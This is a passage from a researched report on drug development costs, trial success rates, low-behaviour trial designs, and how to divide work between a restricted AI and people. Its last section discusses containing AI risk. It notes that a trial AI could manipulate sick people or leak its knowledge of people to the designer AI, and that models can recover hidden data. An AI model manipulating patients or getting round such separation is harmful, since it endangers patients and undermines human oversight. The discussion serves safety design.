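| Phase 3 | $89.3 million | 57.8% | $154 million | $192 million |

FDA review and studies after approval make up the rest.

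Some critics reject the adjustment for time, arguing that research is a regular business cost that drug companies pay out of current sales. Those who accept the adjustment disagree about the rate, and published estimates for the industry range from 8.1% to 14.5%.

### The share that goes to trials

The clinical stage accounts for more than half of the total on every measure, but the preclinical share varies widely:

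| Measure | Preclinical | Clinical | FDA review | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of pocket | 7% | 68% | 2% | 24% |
| With failures | 27% | 61% | 5% | 8% |
| With failures and cost of capital | 40% | 53% | 3% | 4% |

The preclinical share of the cost rises because most failed candidates never reach the expensive trials. For each approved drug, companies pay for about twelve preclinical programs but fewer than two phase 3 programs. They also spend the preclinical money seven to ten years before approval, so with the cost of capital included, each preclinical dollar counts as about $2.50 by approval, compared with about $1.24 for a dollar spent on phase 3.

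However, the preclinical figure is largely an assumption. Sertkaya and Berger found no published data on preclinical spending per candidate, so they used a ratio from a 2016 study by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, in which preclinical spending was 44.6% of clinical spending per approved drug. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data from anonymous companies and didn't fully explain how they calculated the ratio. If the true ratio were half as large, the preclinical share would fall from 40% to 25%, and the clinical share would rise from 53% to 66%. Sertkaya and colleagues mention an earlier, substantially lower estimate of preclinical costs.

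*R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021), a review of cost studies, found that clinical development made up 50 to 58% of the total in the few studies that broke it down. The 53% figure falls within that range, but some of the agreement may come from a shared assumption, because other studies have also used DiMasi's ratio.

### Why the estimates differ

Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, avoided the ratio by comparing the research spending that 264 companies reported to financial regulators with the number of patient-months in each company's trials. A patient-month is one patient in a trial for one month. Each additional patient-month was associated with about $6,500 of additional research spending. The researchers then counted the patient-months behind 38 drugs that the FDA approved in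 2019.

After adjustments for failures and the cost of capital, the median cost of developing a drug was $708 million and the average was $1.31 billion. A few very expensive drugs account for much of the difference. Leaving out two of the 38 drugs, one of them an osteoporosis drug with unusually large trials, lowers the average to $950 million.

This method includes laboratory work and overhead that other estimates leave out or base on assumptions. It also counts trials of the same drug for other diseases. But it can't show how much of the money went to trials, because it spreads all of a company's research spending over its patient-months, and companies with large trials tend to have large laboratories too.

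DiMasi's much-cited estimate of about $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars, which is based on confidential company data, is far higher than Sertkaya and Berger's. Their figure is probably too low in one respect, because it leaves out the cost of developing manufacturing methods and building factories.

### What time costs

On average, the preclinical stage takes 31 months, phase 1 takes 28, phase 2 takes 34, phase 3 takes 38 and FDA review takes 16. The phases overlap, since a company may start phase 2 before the last phase 1 results are in, so the total from the start of preclinical work to approval is about 117 months, almost ten years. About 70 of those months fall between the first human dose and the application for approval.

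Human behavior raises costs most predictably by delaying trials. If slow recruitment makes phase 3 a year longer, the return on all the money spent before phase 3 comes a year later, which adds about $73 million per approved drug at the report's 11% rate. Running the trial for the extra year adds about $20 million more, based on an estimate of about $55,700 a day from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, cited by Swissinfo.

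### Where candidates fail

The government report and the data company Citeline give different success rates. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, an article from Citeline's parent company, reports the rates for 2014 to 2023:

| Step | Government report | Citeline, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical to phase 1 | 68.0% | not given |
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 60.2% | 47% |
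| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 35.9% | 28% |
| Phase 3 to application | 65.5% | 55% |
| Application to approval | 88.3% | 92% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Preclinical stage to approval | 8.5% | not given |

The two best-known success rates are not comparable, because the government report's 8.5% covers candidates from the preclinical stage, while Citeline's 6.7% covers only drugs that have reached people. From phase 1 onward, the government report's rate is 12.5%, almost twice Citeline's. The report combines published studies from as far back as the 1990s, when drugs seem to have succeeded more often. Using Citeline's rates would nearly double the expected cost of preclinical work and phase 1 per approval.

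At the rates in the government report, 32 of every 100 preclinical candidates fail before human testing, 58 fail during the three phases of trials, one fails at FDA review, and between eight and nine reach the market. Most failures therefore occur in the clinical stage, and phase 2 has the lowest success rate in both sets of data.

Norstella attributes the falling success rates mainly to harder diseases and to more competition, which leads companies to drop drugs that would not be the first or best of their kind. Companies also use biomarkers to stop weak drugs earlier, which may explain part of the fall in phase 1 success from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%. These explanations are informed guesses. They don't include patients' behavior, and there is no obvious reason why it would have worsened so quickly.

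### Trials that stop early

A company that stops a trial early often gives a reason in the public registry. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on hand-sorted reasons and used it to classify 28,561 stopped trials. Insufficient enrollment was the most common reason, at 36.67%. Only 7.6% stopped because the treatment didn't seem to be working or the trial had no prospect of showing a benefit, and 3.38% stopped because of safety problems or side effects.

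These figures cover only stopped trials, which make up 7.9% of all trials. Low enrollment therefore ended about 3% of all trials, somewhat less than in the German and Californian registry sample. Most drugs that don't work fail in trials that run to the end, which the figures leave out, so they can't show whether human behavior defeats more drugs than biology does. A stopped trial also doesn't have to end a drug program, because the company can try again with other clinics or looser entry rules.

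The stated reason for stopping a trial may not be the real one either. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues checked whether human genetics linked each drug's target to the disease. Trials stopped for poor results had less of this genetic support than other trials, as expected. Trials stopped for low enrollment also had less, which surprised the researchers. Weak genetic support wouldn't itself keep patients from enrolling, so some of the companies running these trials had probably lost confidence in the drug and put less effort into recruitment. Trials stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which had nothing to do with the drugs, showed no such pattern.

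### Failures that look biological

Studies of whole drug programs, by contrast, attribute most failures to biology. *Need for NAMs* (2026) combined 36 datasets on clinical failures from 1963 to 2016. On average, 77% of the failures had biological causes, such as too little benefit, toxicity or poor absorption, and the rest had commercial, strategic or other causes. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026) attributes about 50% of failures to lack of efficacy and 25% to safety.

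But "lack of efficacy" doesn't explain why a trial failed, because skipped pills can produce the same result as a drug that doesn't work. A critic objected that the 77% figure confuses where a failure appears with what caused it. *Six decades of evidence* (2026) replies that the figure counts only the reasons companies and earlier studies reported. It therefore includes an unknown number of false negatives, which are effective drugs that failed in a trial.

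Burt, Button and colleagues (2017), in *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, estimated how many effective drugs might fail in trials. They simulated 100 drugs entering phase 2, of which 25 were effective. Phase 2 had 50% power, and a drug then had to succeed in two phase 3 trials with 90% power each. Phase 2 eliminated 12.5 of the effective drugs and phase 3 another 2.4, leaving about 10. About 15 of the 90 failures, or one in six, were therefore false negatives.

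The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 10 of the 100 drugs worked, the same calculation would give 6 false negatives among 96 failures. The 50% power is also uncertain, and Burt and colleagues cite a review of neuroscience studies for it.

Many phase 2 trials have low power simply because they are small, so behavior would account for only some of these false negatives. But skipped pills could easily lower power this much. If 30% of the drug group take no pills, the power of a trial designed for 80% falls to 50%. When Burt and colleagues raised phase 2 power from 50% to 80%, false negatives fell from 15 to 9. If skipped pills were the whole reason for the low power, they would explain about 6 of the 90 failures.

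Biological and behavioral causes can also combine to make a trial fail, so dividing failures neatly into the two kinds is misleading. In the knee trial, if 30% of patients skip the drug, one that lowers pain by one point has a 50% chance of success, while one that lowers it by two points has about a 98% chance. When the weaker drug fails, its modest effect and the skipped pills both contribute, and fixing either might have made the trial succeed.

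Nobody has counted false negatives because companies usually stop testing a drug after it fails, whereas the next trial may expose a false positive. Researchers know that the failure of HIV prevention pills in the VOICE trial was misleading because other trials showed that the pills work. No such evidence exists for suzetrigine in sciatica.

A narrow miss doesn't prove that a drug works, either. *Beyond the P Value* (2026), a guide to interpreting cancer trials, gives LEAP-002 as an example of a false negative. In this liver cancer trial, patients on a combination of two drugs lived a median of 21.2 months, compared with 19 months on one of the drugs alone. The P value was 0.023, just above the preset limit of 0.019. The combination may well help, but a difference that narrowly misses the limit can be due to chance. To count false negatives properly, researchers would have to retest a random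 sample of failed drugs in larger trials with reliable adherence, and no company has much reason to pay for that.

### Painkillers and anti-infective drugs

If behavior were a major cause of high costs, drugs judged by patients' reports should cost more to develop than drugs judged by laboratory tests. The government report's figures seem to confirm this. Drugs for pain and anesthesia have the highest expected capitalized cost of the 13 groups, at $1,756 million, and anti-infective drugs have the lowest, at $379 million.

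| | Pain and anesthesia | Anti-infective |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per phase 3 trial | 1,209 | 575 |
| Cost per phase 3 patient | $60,751 | $30,001 |
| Phase 3 cost per candidate | $214.4 million | $41.6 million |
| Time in FDA review | 31.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Chance of approval from the preclinical stage | 8.5% | 15.5% |

Painkiller trials are about twice as large, as expected if inconsistent pain ratings and strong placebo responses make the effect hard to detect. They also cost twice as much per patient, perhaps partly because of daily diaries and extra visits. But a large trial is not necessarily a sign of unreliable reports, since cardiovascular trials, many of which count deaths and heart attacks or measure blood pressure, are almost as large, averaging 1,151 patients.

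Trial size also explains only about a fifth of the cost gap between the two groups. If painkiller trials had 575 patients in phase 3, their clinical cost would fall by about $280 million per approval. The long FDA review adds about $250 million to the cost of a painkiller, because it delays the return on all the earlier spending. Patients' behavior during the trials probably doesn't cause that delay.

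Nearly half of the cost gap between painkillers and anti-infectives comes from preclinical work, which the researchers never measured. The model's estimated preclinical cost is about $764 million per approved painkiller and $136 million per approved anti-infective. The model sets preclinical spending at 44.6% of clinical spending, so drugs with more expensive trials are automatically assigned higher laboratory costs. The report contains no evidence that painkillers cost more to develop in the laboratory.

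The success rates can't settle the question either. Sertkaya and Berger used the average success rate for all drugs because they had no separate rate for painkillers, so their figures don't show whether painkillers fail more often than other drugs. Anti-infectives succeed more often than average, but there is a good biological explanation. Researchers can grow many microbes in a dish and see whether a drug kills them, but they can't test in a dish whether a drug will relieve a person's back pain.

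The comparison therefore fits the idea that behavior makes painkiller trials larger and more expensive, but it gives no reason to think behavior accounts for most of the $1.4 billion difference.

### Failures decided before the trial

A drug can fail in phase 2 because researchers chose the wrong target years earlier. Researchers can use genetics to test how often this happens. Some people are born with a variant that makes a particular gene less active. If they get a disease less often than others, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may prevent or treat the disease. The variant works somewhat like a lifelong drug whose effect doesn't depend on people remembering to take it.

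Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, checked 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases for genetic evidence linking the two. Pairs with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market as pairs without it. In most areas of medicine, the advantage was largest in phases 2 and 3, when trials test whether the drug works.

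Patients don't know whether their drug's target has genetic support, so that support shouldn't affect how many pills they skip. The difference in success rates is therefore good evidence that many drugs fail because of the choice of target. The difference could also arise if genetic support were more common for diseases with reliable endpoints, such as high cholesterol. But Minikel and colleagues found that drugs with genetic support succeeded more often in nearly all of the 17 areas of medicine they examined, and more than twice as often in 11 of them.

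A more serious objection is that researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programs had begun. Scientists may study a gene more closely once a drug targeting it succeeds, which would make genetics look better at predicting success than it is. Two findings reduce this concern. The year the support appeared made no significant difference to how well it predicted success, and King, Davis and Degner found in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (2019) that genetic evidence from diseases caused by a single gene also predicted later approvals. Minikel and colleagues relied partly on proprietary data, which made their result hard to check, but *ct-validation* (2026) provides open software that replicates it.

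Genetics still leaves most failures unexplained. If 10% of drugs without genetic support reach the market, only 26% of those with it will. Only 4.8% of the target–disease pairs now in trials have such support. Genetic evidence may also be least useful for drugs that relieve symptoms. Minikel and colleagues found that targets used against many different diseases, including two common targets of painkillers, were less likely to have genetic support. Better genetics could therefore help least with painkillers, whose trials may be the most affected by patients' unreliable reports.

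### Two ways to make approval cheaper

The government report's figures make it possible to compare an improvement in biology with an improvement in trials. Suppose better targets raise the phase 2 success rate from 35.9% to 50%, and nothing else changes. The overall success rate then becomes

0.68 × 0.602 × 0.50 × 0.655 × 0.883 = 0.118

or 11.8% instead of 8.5%. Companies would need between eight and nine preclinical candidates per approval instead of about twelve. This would save about $84 million per approved drug before capital costs, and about $177 million after them.

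Improvements of this size may be possible. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* (2026) reports that Pfizer raised its phase 2 success rate from 19% to 53%, and attributes the increase to Pfizer's use of biomarkers in its trials. But a company can also raise its success rate by choosing safer projects. AI-discovered drugs have so far done no better than others in phase 2.

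Suppose more efficient trials halved the number of patients needed in phase 3. The expected cost of phase 3, about $154 million per approval, would also halve, saving about $77 million before capital costs and $96 million with them included. Higher phase 2 success would save a similar amount before capital costs, but it would also reduce the early spending that takes longest to earn a return.

The $77 million is probably an upper limit, because it assumes that costs fall in proportion to the number of patients. According to Sertkaya and Berger, the costs tied directly to patients make up 10 to 70% of a trial's total, depending on the disease and phase. A smaller trial also gives less information about safety. If a side effect affects one patient in 200, a trial with 315 people on the drug has a 79% chance of including at least one case, while a trial with half as many has a 55% chance.

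Halving enrollment without losing power also requires a large change in behavior or measurement. By the dilution rule, for example, the share of patients who take the drug would have to rise from 65% to 92%. Alternatively, the standard deviation of the scores could fall by 29%.

An AI without models of people is much better suited to improving phase 2 success than adherence, since it could search genetic and laboratory data for drug targets without predicting what patients will do. It could improve adherence mainly by designing longer-acting drugs, like lenacapavir.

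## Trials that depend least on behavior

Some trials avoid most of the problems with enrollment, adherence and patients' reports. Staff can give the drug, a blood test or a death record can provide the endpoint, and for a few drugs the FDA accepts proof of benefit from animals alone. If drug testing always depends on human behavior, it should do so even in these cases.

### Supervised doses and one-time treatments

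A company that wants to sell a generic copy of an approved pill usually has to show only that the copy delivers the same amount of drug to the blood at about the same speed. A few dozen healthy volunteers stay in a clinic, fast overnight and swallow one of the two pills in front of staff, who take blood samples over the following hours or days. After a break that lets the drug clear, each volunteer takes the other pill.

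The copy passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of average blood levels, copy to original, lies entirely between 0.80 and 1.25. Researchers calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

σ√(2/N)

Here N is the number of volunteers and σ measures how much one person's level varies between occasions. With 24 volunteers and σ = 0.2, the standard error is about 0.058. If the copy's average level is 95% of the original's, the interval runs from 0.86 to 1.05 and the copy passes. If the average is 88% of the original's, the interval runs from just under 0.80 to 0.97 and the copy fails.

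Behavior can affect this result only a little. A volunteer who hides the pill under the tongue will have no drug in the blood, so staff will notice. But volunteers still have to agree to take part, come back for the second dose, and tell the truth about other drugs they are taking.

The test can be this simple because earlier trials showed that the original drug works. Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018) note in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* that regulators always examine how a drug enters, moves through and leaves the body. For a new molecule, that information helps set the dose but doesn't show that the drug treats the disease.

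Patients also can't skip doses of a one-time gene therapy, and some of these therapies are new treatments rather than copies of existing drugs. Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle. The FDA gave it early approval in 2023 because muscle samples showed that treated boys were making a shortened version of the protein they lacked. In a later placebo-controlled trial with 125 boys, scores for movements such as standing up and running rose over a year by 2.6 points with the therapy and 1.9 with placebo, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.24). The protein measurement didn't depend on effort, as the movement scores partly did, but it couldn't show whether the boys would move better.

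Fayuvi, a gene therapy for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, also had a promising biomarker. Children with this disease lack an enzyme that breaks down heparan sulfate, which builds up and damages the brain. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Ultragenyx Submits Biologics License Application to the U.S. FDA for UX111*, the FDA had agreed that heparan sulfate levels in spinal fluid could support an early approval. But when the FDA (2026) announced the approval in September, it cited cognitive scores. Treated children aged 2 to 5 kept or improved their abilities, unlike untreated children in historical records.

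The study had no placebo group, and everyone knew which children had received the therapy. A small child's score depends on attention and cooperation, and a hopeful examiner might score generously. Families who enter a trial may also get an earlier diagnosis or better care than those in old records. These influences matter less when untreated children reliably lose abilities, but a biomarker would have avoided relying on the child's cooperation and the examiner's scoring.

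### Dexamethasone in the RECOVERY trial

RECOVERY tested treatments for people in British hospitals with COVID-19. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2021) reports the results for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. The researchers randomly assigned 2,104 patients to usual care plus 6 mg of the drug once a day for up to ten days, and 4,321 to usual care alone. There was no placebo, so patients and doctors knew who received the drug. The endpoint was death within 28 days.

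| Breathing support at the start | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |

The lack of blinding probably did little harm, because a patient's hope is unlikely to prevent death from lung failure. Staff gave the drug in the hospital, and the researchers could follow patients after discharge through hospital and national death records. Knowing who received the drug might have led doctors to care for the two groups differently, but enthusiasm for the drug doesn't easily explain why it helped the sickest patients most and possibly harmed those who needed no oxygen. A plausible biological explanation is that severe COVID-19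 involves excessive inflammation, which steroids suppress, while patients with milder disease still need their full immune response.

Few patients departed from their assigned treatment. About 95% of the dexamethasone group received at least one dose, and about 8% of the usual-care group received a steroid anyway. By the dilution rule, the measured reduction of 2.8 percentage points would have been about 3.2 points if everyone had followed their assignment. In TORCH, the three-year inhaler trial, switching may have hidden much more of the benefit.

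Blinding would have mattered more for some of the other outcomes. Doctors decide when a patient goes home or needs a ventilator, and a doctor who believes in the drug might discharge a treated patient sooner.

Hospital staff also had to enroll patients. They were working in overcrowded wards, so the organizers kept the forms short and used data that hospitals already collected. That required a good understanding of what exhausted doctors would be willing to do. The trial also needed many patients. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 25.7% to 22.9% with 80% power would take about 3,700 people in each of two equal groups. RECOVERY could find its patients within months because the same disease was filling hospitals across the country.

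### Surrogate endpoints

Most diseases don't kill a quarter of patients in a month, so a trial can get an answer sooner and with fewer patients by measuring a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for a health outcome. If earlier research has firmly established that the surrogate predicts benefit, the FDA can grant ordinary approval. If the surrogate is only reasonably likely to predict benefit, the FDA can grant accelerated approval for a serious disease and normally requires the company to confirm the benefit in a further trial.

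The FDA used the second route in March 2026 for Avlayah, a treatment for Hunter syndrome, in which heparan sulfate also builds up in the brain. PharmTech's *Denali's Avlayah Approved as First Agent for Hunter Syndrome Neurologic Symptoms* (2026) reports that the main study had 47 children and no comparison group. After 24 weeks, heparan sulfate in their spinal fluid had fallen by an average of 91%, and 93% of them had levels below the upper limit of normal. The hopes of the children and their parents could not have produced that drop, but the drop alone does not show whether the children's minds are protected.

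Following Aronson and colleagues, suppose a drug is meant to improve health by changing a bodily measurement. A trial showing that the drug changes the measurement provides evidence for that step, but showing that the change improves health requires other evidence.

For HIV, that other evidence was strong. The FDA approved indinavir in 1996 because it lowered the amount of virus in the blood and raised the number of immune cells. Hammer, Squires and colleagues (1997) then tested it in 1,156 patients who were all taking two other HIV drugs. Six percent of those who also took indinavir developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others. The virus destroys the immune system, which gave researchers good reason to expect that suppressing it would help.

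Fewer extra heartbeats after a heart attack proved a dangerously misleading surrogate for survival. Patients who had many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. To test this practice, researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats became less frequent to continue treatment or take placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991).

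The drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, in every one of these patients, yet more than twice as many died on the drugs as on placebo. The extra beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, and the drugs could trigger more dangerous rhythms. Patients' behavior can't explain the result, and better adherence would probably have led to more deaths.

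A trial with a surrogate endpoint still depends on adherence. Patients on indinavir, for example, had to take it every eight hours, and HIV could rebound if they stopped.

### Proof of benefit in animals

For some drugs, researchers can't ethically or practically test whether the treatment works in people. They can't expose volunteers to nerve gas or anthrax, and smallpox no longer occurs naturally. Since 2002, the FDA's Animal Rule has allowed approval in such cases on the basis of animal studies if four conditions hold:

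1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the disease or poison causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
2. The drug works in more than one animal species, unless a single species is a well-established guide to the human response.
3. The animal endpoint, usually survival, clearly corresponds to the benefit wanted in people.
4. Data on how the drug behaves in animals and people allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

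The company must still test the drug's safety in people, and must study its benefit in patients if an outbreak or attack makes that possible.

Tecovirimat, an antiviral pill for smallpox, was approved this way in 2018. It blocks a protein that smallpox and related viruses need to spread through the body. *From neglected to notoriety* lists the main evidence, which included four studies in monkeys with otherwise lethal infections and safety data from 359 healthy adults. *Oral Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Smallpox* (Grosenbach, Honeychurch and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 90% of the monkeys survived at the effective dose. The researchers chose a human dose that produced higher blood levels of the drug in volunteers than those that had protected the animals.

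This program depended on human behavior about as little as a drug program can. The evidence of benefit came entirely from animals, so nobody had to recruit patients, ask them how they felt or persuade them to keep taking pills. The volunteers' adherence and side effects did matter for safety and dosing. In an outbreak, however, people would have to recognize the illness, seek care quickly and take capsules for 14 days, with a fatty meal because the body absorbs the drug poorly without food.

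### Tecovirimat against mpox

Mpox is a less deadly relative of smallpox, and its spread since 2022 let researchers test tecovirimat in patients. The first large trial, PALM007, took place in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where clade I, the more dangerous of the virus's two main branches, was circulating. The researchers randomly assigned 597 patients to tecovirimat or placebo, and all of them received good hospital care. Neither patients nor staff knew who was getting the drug.

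*Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2025) reports that patients' skin lesions healed after a median of seven days on the drug and eight on placebo. The healing rate was 13% higher with the drug (95% interval, 3% lower to 31% higher), so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. About 1.7% of the patients died, with no difference between the groups. That was less than half the usual death rate for mpox in the country, perhaps because the patients received good nursing, food and treatment for other infections.

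STOMP tested tecovirimat in several countries against clade II, the milder branch of the mpox virus. It randomly assigned two patients to the drug for every one assigned to placebo. People with severe disease or a high risk of it received the drug without a comparison group, so the blinded results apply to mild and moderate cases. *Evaluating the advancements and efficacies in pharmacological Mpox treatments* reports that an interim analysis found no difference in healing time or pain between the drug and placebo groups, and that the researchers stopped enrollment early.

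*Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* lists two more placebo-controlled trials with the same result: UNITY, which had 480 participants in Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland, and PLATINUM-UK. Inaccurate reports from patients probably don't explain the failures. In PLATINUM, for example, a committee that didn't know who had received the drug checked self-reported healing against photographs, according to *Current Clinical Trials for the Monkeypox Virus*.

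Skipped doses don't explain PALM007 well either, because the patients were in the hospital. Late treatment is a more plausible explanation. The animal studies found the greatest benefit when treatment began early, according to *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*. *Mpox 2022 to 2025 Update* notes that most STOMP participants started after more than five days. Researchers can choose when to treat a monkey they have infected, but a person has to notice a rash, decide to see a doctor and then join the trial. The review *Mpox* suggests that low drug levels in blood and tissue may also have contributed.

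*Monkeypox Virus* cites secondary analyses that suggest a possible benefit with early treatment or against severe disease. This fits the animal results, but when a trial's main result is negative, some subgroup will often look promising by chance.

These trials don't prove that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. Smallpox is caused by a different virus and killed about three in ten patients, while nearly everyone in the mpox trials recovered, even without the drug. A treatment can prevent death from an overwhelming infection and still do little to help a mild one heal faster. The animal studies measured survival, but too few people died in the human trials to test whether the drug improves it.

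Still, the difference between the viruses is only a partial excuse, because the monkeys in the main studies had received the mpox virus. Higashi-Kuwata, Kato and colleagues, in *Tecovirimat is active against various MPXV strains*, found that the drug also stopped that virus in laboratory dishes. It saved infected monkeys but gave no clear benefit to people who caught the virus. The trials are even more direct evidence against the decisions of regulators in Europe, Britain and Japan, who had approved tecovirimat for mpox itself based on animal data.

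### Treatments designed for a few patients

In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as KJ, whose liver couldn't clear ammonia from his blood, with a gene-editing drug designed for his own mutation. *FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (OTS, 2026) reports that he was already on the liver transplant list and that the FDA cleared the treatment plan after a one-week review. A randomized trial was impossible because no other patient needed the same drug.

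That November, Prasad and Makary proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such treatments (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA leaders propose new ‘plausible mechanism’ pathway for bespoke medicines*). The FDA followed with draft guidance in February 2026. A developer has to identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the therapy acts on it or on a closely related process, and confirm that the therapy has hit its target in the patient. The developer also needs good records of how the disease progresses without treatment. For ordinary approval, patients must do better than those records predict, or improve on a biomarker known to predict benefit.

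The guidance allows the first study in people to provide the main evidence, and each patient's condition before treatment can serve as the comparison if the disease's course without treatment is predictable enough. The guidance doesn't lower the legal standard for approval, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

A few patients can provide strong evidence that a treatment works if the disease predictably persists without it. Suppose three patients receive a treatment and all improve. If only 5% of untreated patients would improve in that time, as might happen with a progressive genetic disease, the chance that all three would have improved anyway is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. If 40% would improve, as might happen with back pain, the chance is 0.4³, or about 1 in 16, so the same result provides very little evidence.

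The calculation also assumes that the new patients resemble those in the old records, the same assumption that makes the Fayuvi result less certain.

A second draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), appeared in October. MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* explains that a company could put several versions of a gene editor, each for a different mutation in the same gene, into one application and define in advance which parts may change. After approval, the company could add a version for a new mutation without a new trial if existing clinical evidence and laboratory tests supported it well enough. It would still have to check every version for unintended edits. MichBio cautions that the draft doesn't establish that laboratory results will predict what happens to patients.

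By early December 2026, the pathway was still based on proposals. The February document was marked as a draft in June, and the comment period for the October one closed on November 27. Neither is binding. Prasad and Makary have left the posts they held when they proposed the pathway, although the FDA under its acting commissioner has since begun a broader review of how it judges drugs for rare diseases. Ropes & Gray points out that the agency had recently rejected several rare-disease treatments backed by similar evidence and asked for randomized trials, so it isn't clear how flexible the agency will be in practice.

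### Which drugs qualify

Generic drugs are by far the most common case. They fill about nine out of ten American prescriptions, and most have to pass only a supervised test of blood levels. But they contain no new molecule, so they do not help with proving that a new drug works.

Downing, Aminawung and colleagues (2014) examined the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2005 to 2012 and found that for about 45% of their approved uses, all the main trials relied on surrogate endpoints. The drugs tested this way included treatments for diabetes and high cholesterol, which patients take at home for years, so many of the trials still depended on adherence.

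Trial designs that depend less on behavior apply to fewer drugs. A trial like RECOVERY needs a disease that brings many people to the hospital and soon kills many of them, such as sepsis or a severe stroke. Gene therapies and individualized treatments mostly suit diseases with a known genetic cause, which usually affect few people each. The FDA has granted fewer than two dozen approvals under the Animal Rule since 2002, mainly for anthrax, plague, smallpox, radiation and chemical weapons.

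Even in these cases, somebody has to volunteer for a safety study, consent for a child or bring a sick relative to the hospital, so some dependence on behavior is unavoidable, though it can be too small to change the result. A trial of a new migraine pill necessarily depends on behavior much more, because patients take the pill at home and have to report whether it worked. The FDA has no reason to accept animal evidence instead when millions of people with migraine could join a trial.

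## Dividing the work between a restricted AI and people

An AI without models of people could do much of the work of designing a drug but only part of the testing. Its developers have to decide where its job ends, who takes over, and what it may learn from the results.

### Three arrangements

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI delivers a molecule and people do everything afterward. The AI can help directly only with preclinical work, which accounts for perhaps 25% to 40% of the cost of an approved drug, although a better target would also prevent some failed trials. People must do even the calculations the AI could do well. This arrangement barely weakens the safety argument, because the AI learns about patients only through the requirements people write for it, such as asking for a pill instead of an injection.

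A broader arrangement also gives the AI clinical tasks that people can state without mentioning anyone's thoughts or habits, such as dose modeling. If a drug has a half-life of 12 hours, its level in the blood falls to 25% after one day and about 6% after two, so missing a daily pill matters a lot. With a half-life of 48 hours, the level falls only to about 71% after one day and 50% after two. People who know that patients forget pills can require the level to stay above a certain limit when patients miss one dose in seven. The AI can then work out which doses and half-lives meet that requirement.

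The safety argument weakens with every file of patient data the AI receives. Replacing names with numbers and complaints with codes does not remove all traces of behavior, because a model can often infer what someone has deleted. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, removed every description of the drug from trial records and asked a language model to guess what it was. The model named the right drug class 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, because it could infer the class from the disease, the endpoint and the entry rules. Similarly, an AI given a file without patients' reasons for leaving might still infer them from a lowered dose followed by missed visits.

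Koyun recommends measuring how much of the hidden information a model can recover. Developers could test a file this way on an ordinary AI before giving it to the restricted one, which should recover less because it knows less about people. They should also wait until the trial is over before sharing the file with the restricted AI. Aggarwal and Bhatt (2026) warn in *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* that an AI with access to large amounts of trial data might work out who is receiving the drug.

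In the third arrangement, a second, ordinary AI that models people runs the trials. It could help with recruitment, questionnaires and adherence, which the restricted AI can't do well. But the safety argument would cover only the restricted AI. The trial AI would have the psychological knowledge that the restriction was meant to avoid, and its job would include persuading sick people to enroll and stay in the trial.

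Some protection would remain as long as the two systems were kept apart, since neither could both invent a powerful molecule and manipulate people into taking it. If the trial AI writes free-text reports for the designer, it can pass on what it knows about people, even by accident. It would pass on much less if it filled in a short form with fixed numerical fields, which people then checked.

A company can combine these arrangements, probably most sensibly by giving the restricted AI the design work and the calculations that need no patient-level data, and using ordinary AI only for narrow trial tasks under human supervision. How much it gains from ordinary AI depends on how well the existing tools work.

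### AI tools already used in trials

Some of these tools need to model only a disease, while others model what patients will do or feel:

| Tool | What it models | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted control outcomes | Disease, and for some endpoints behavior | Patients' data from before treatment |
| Patient matching | Disease | Doctors' notes and test results |
| Endpoint checking | Disease | Hospital records |
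| Pill recognition | Neither, only objects in an image | Photographs and videos |
| Adherence prediction | Behavior | Each patient's history of taking doses |
| Placebo and dropout prediction | Behavior | Interviews and questionnaires |
| Simulated participants | Behavior | Personal details and attitudes |

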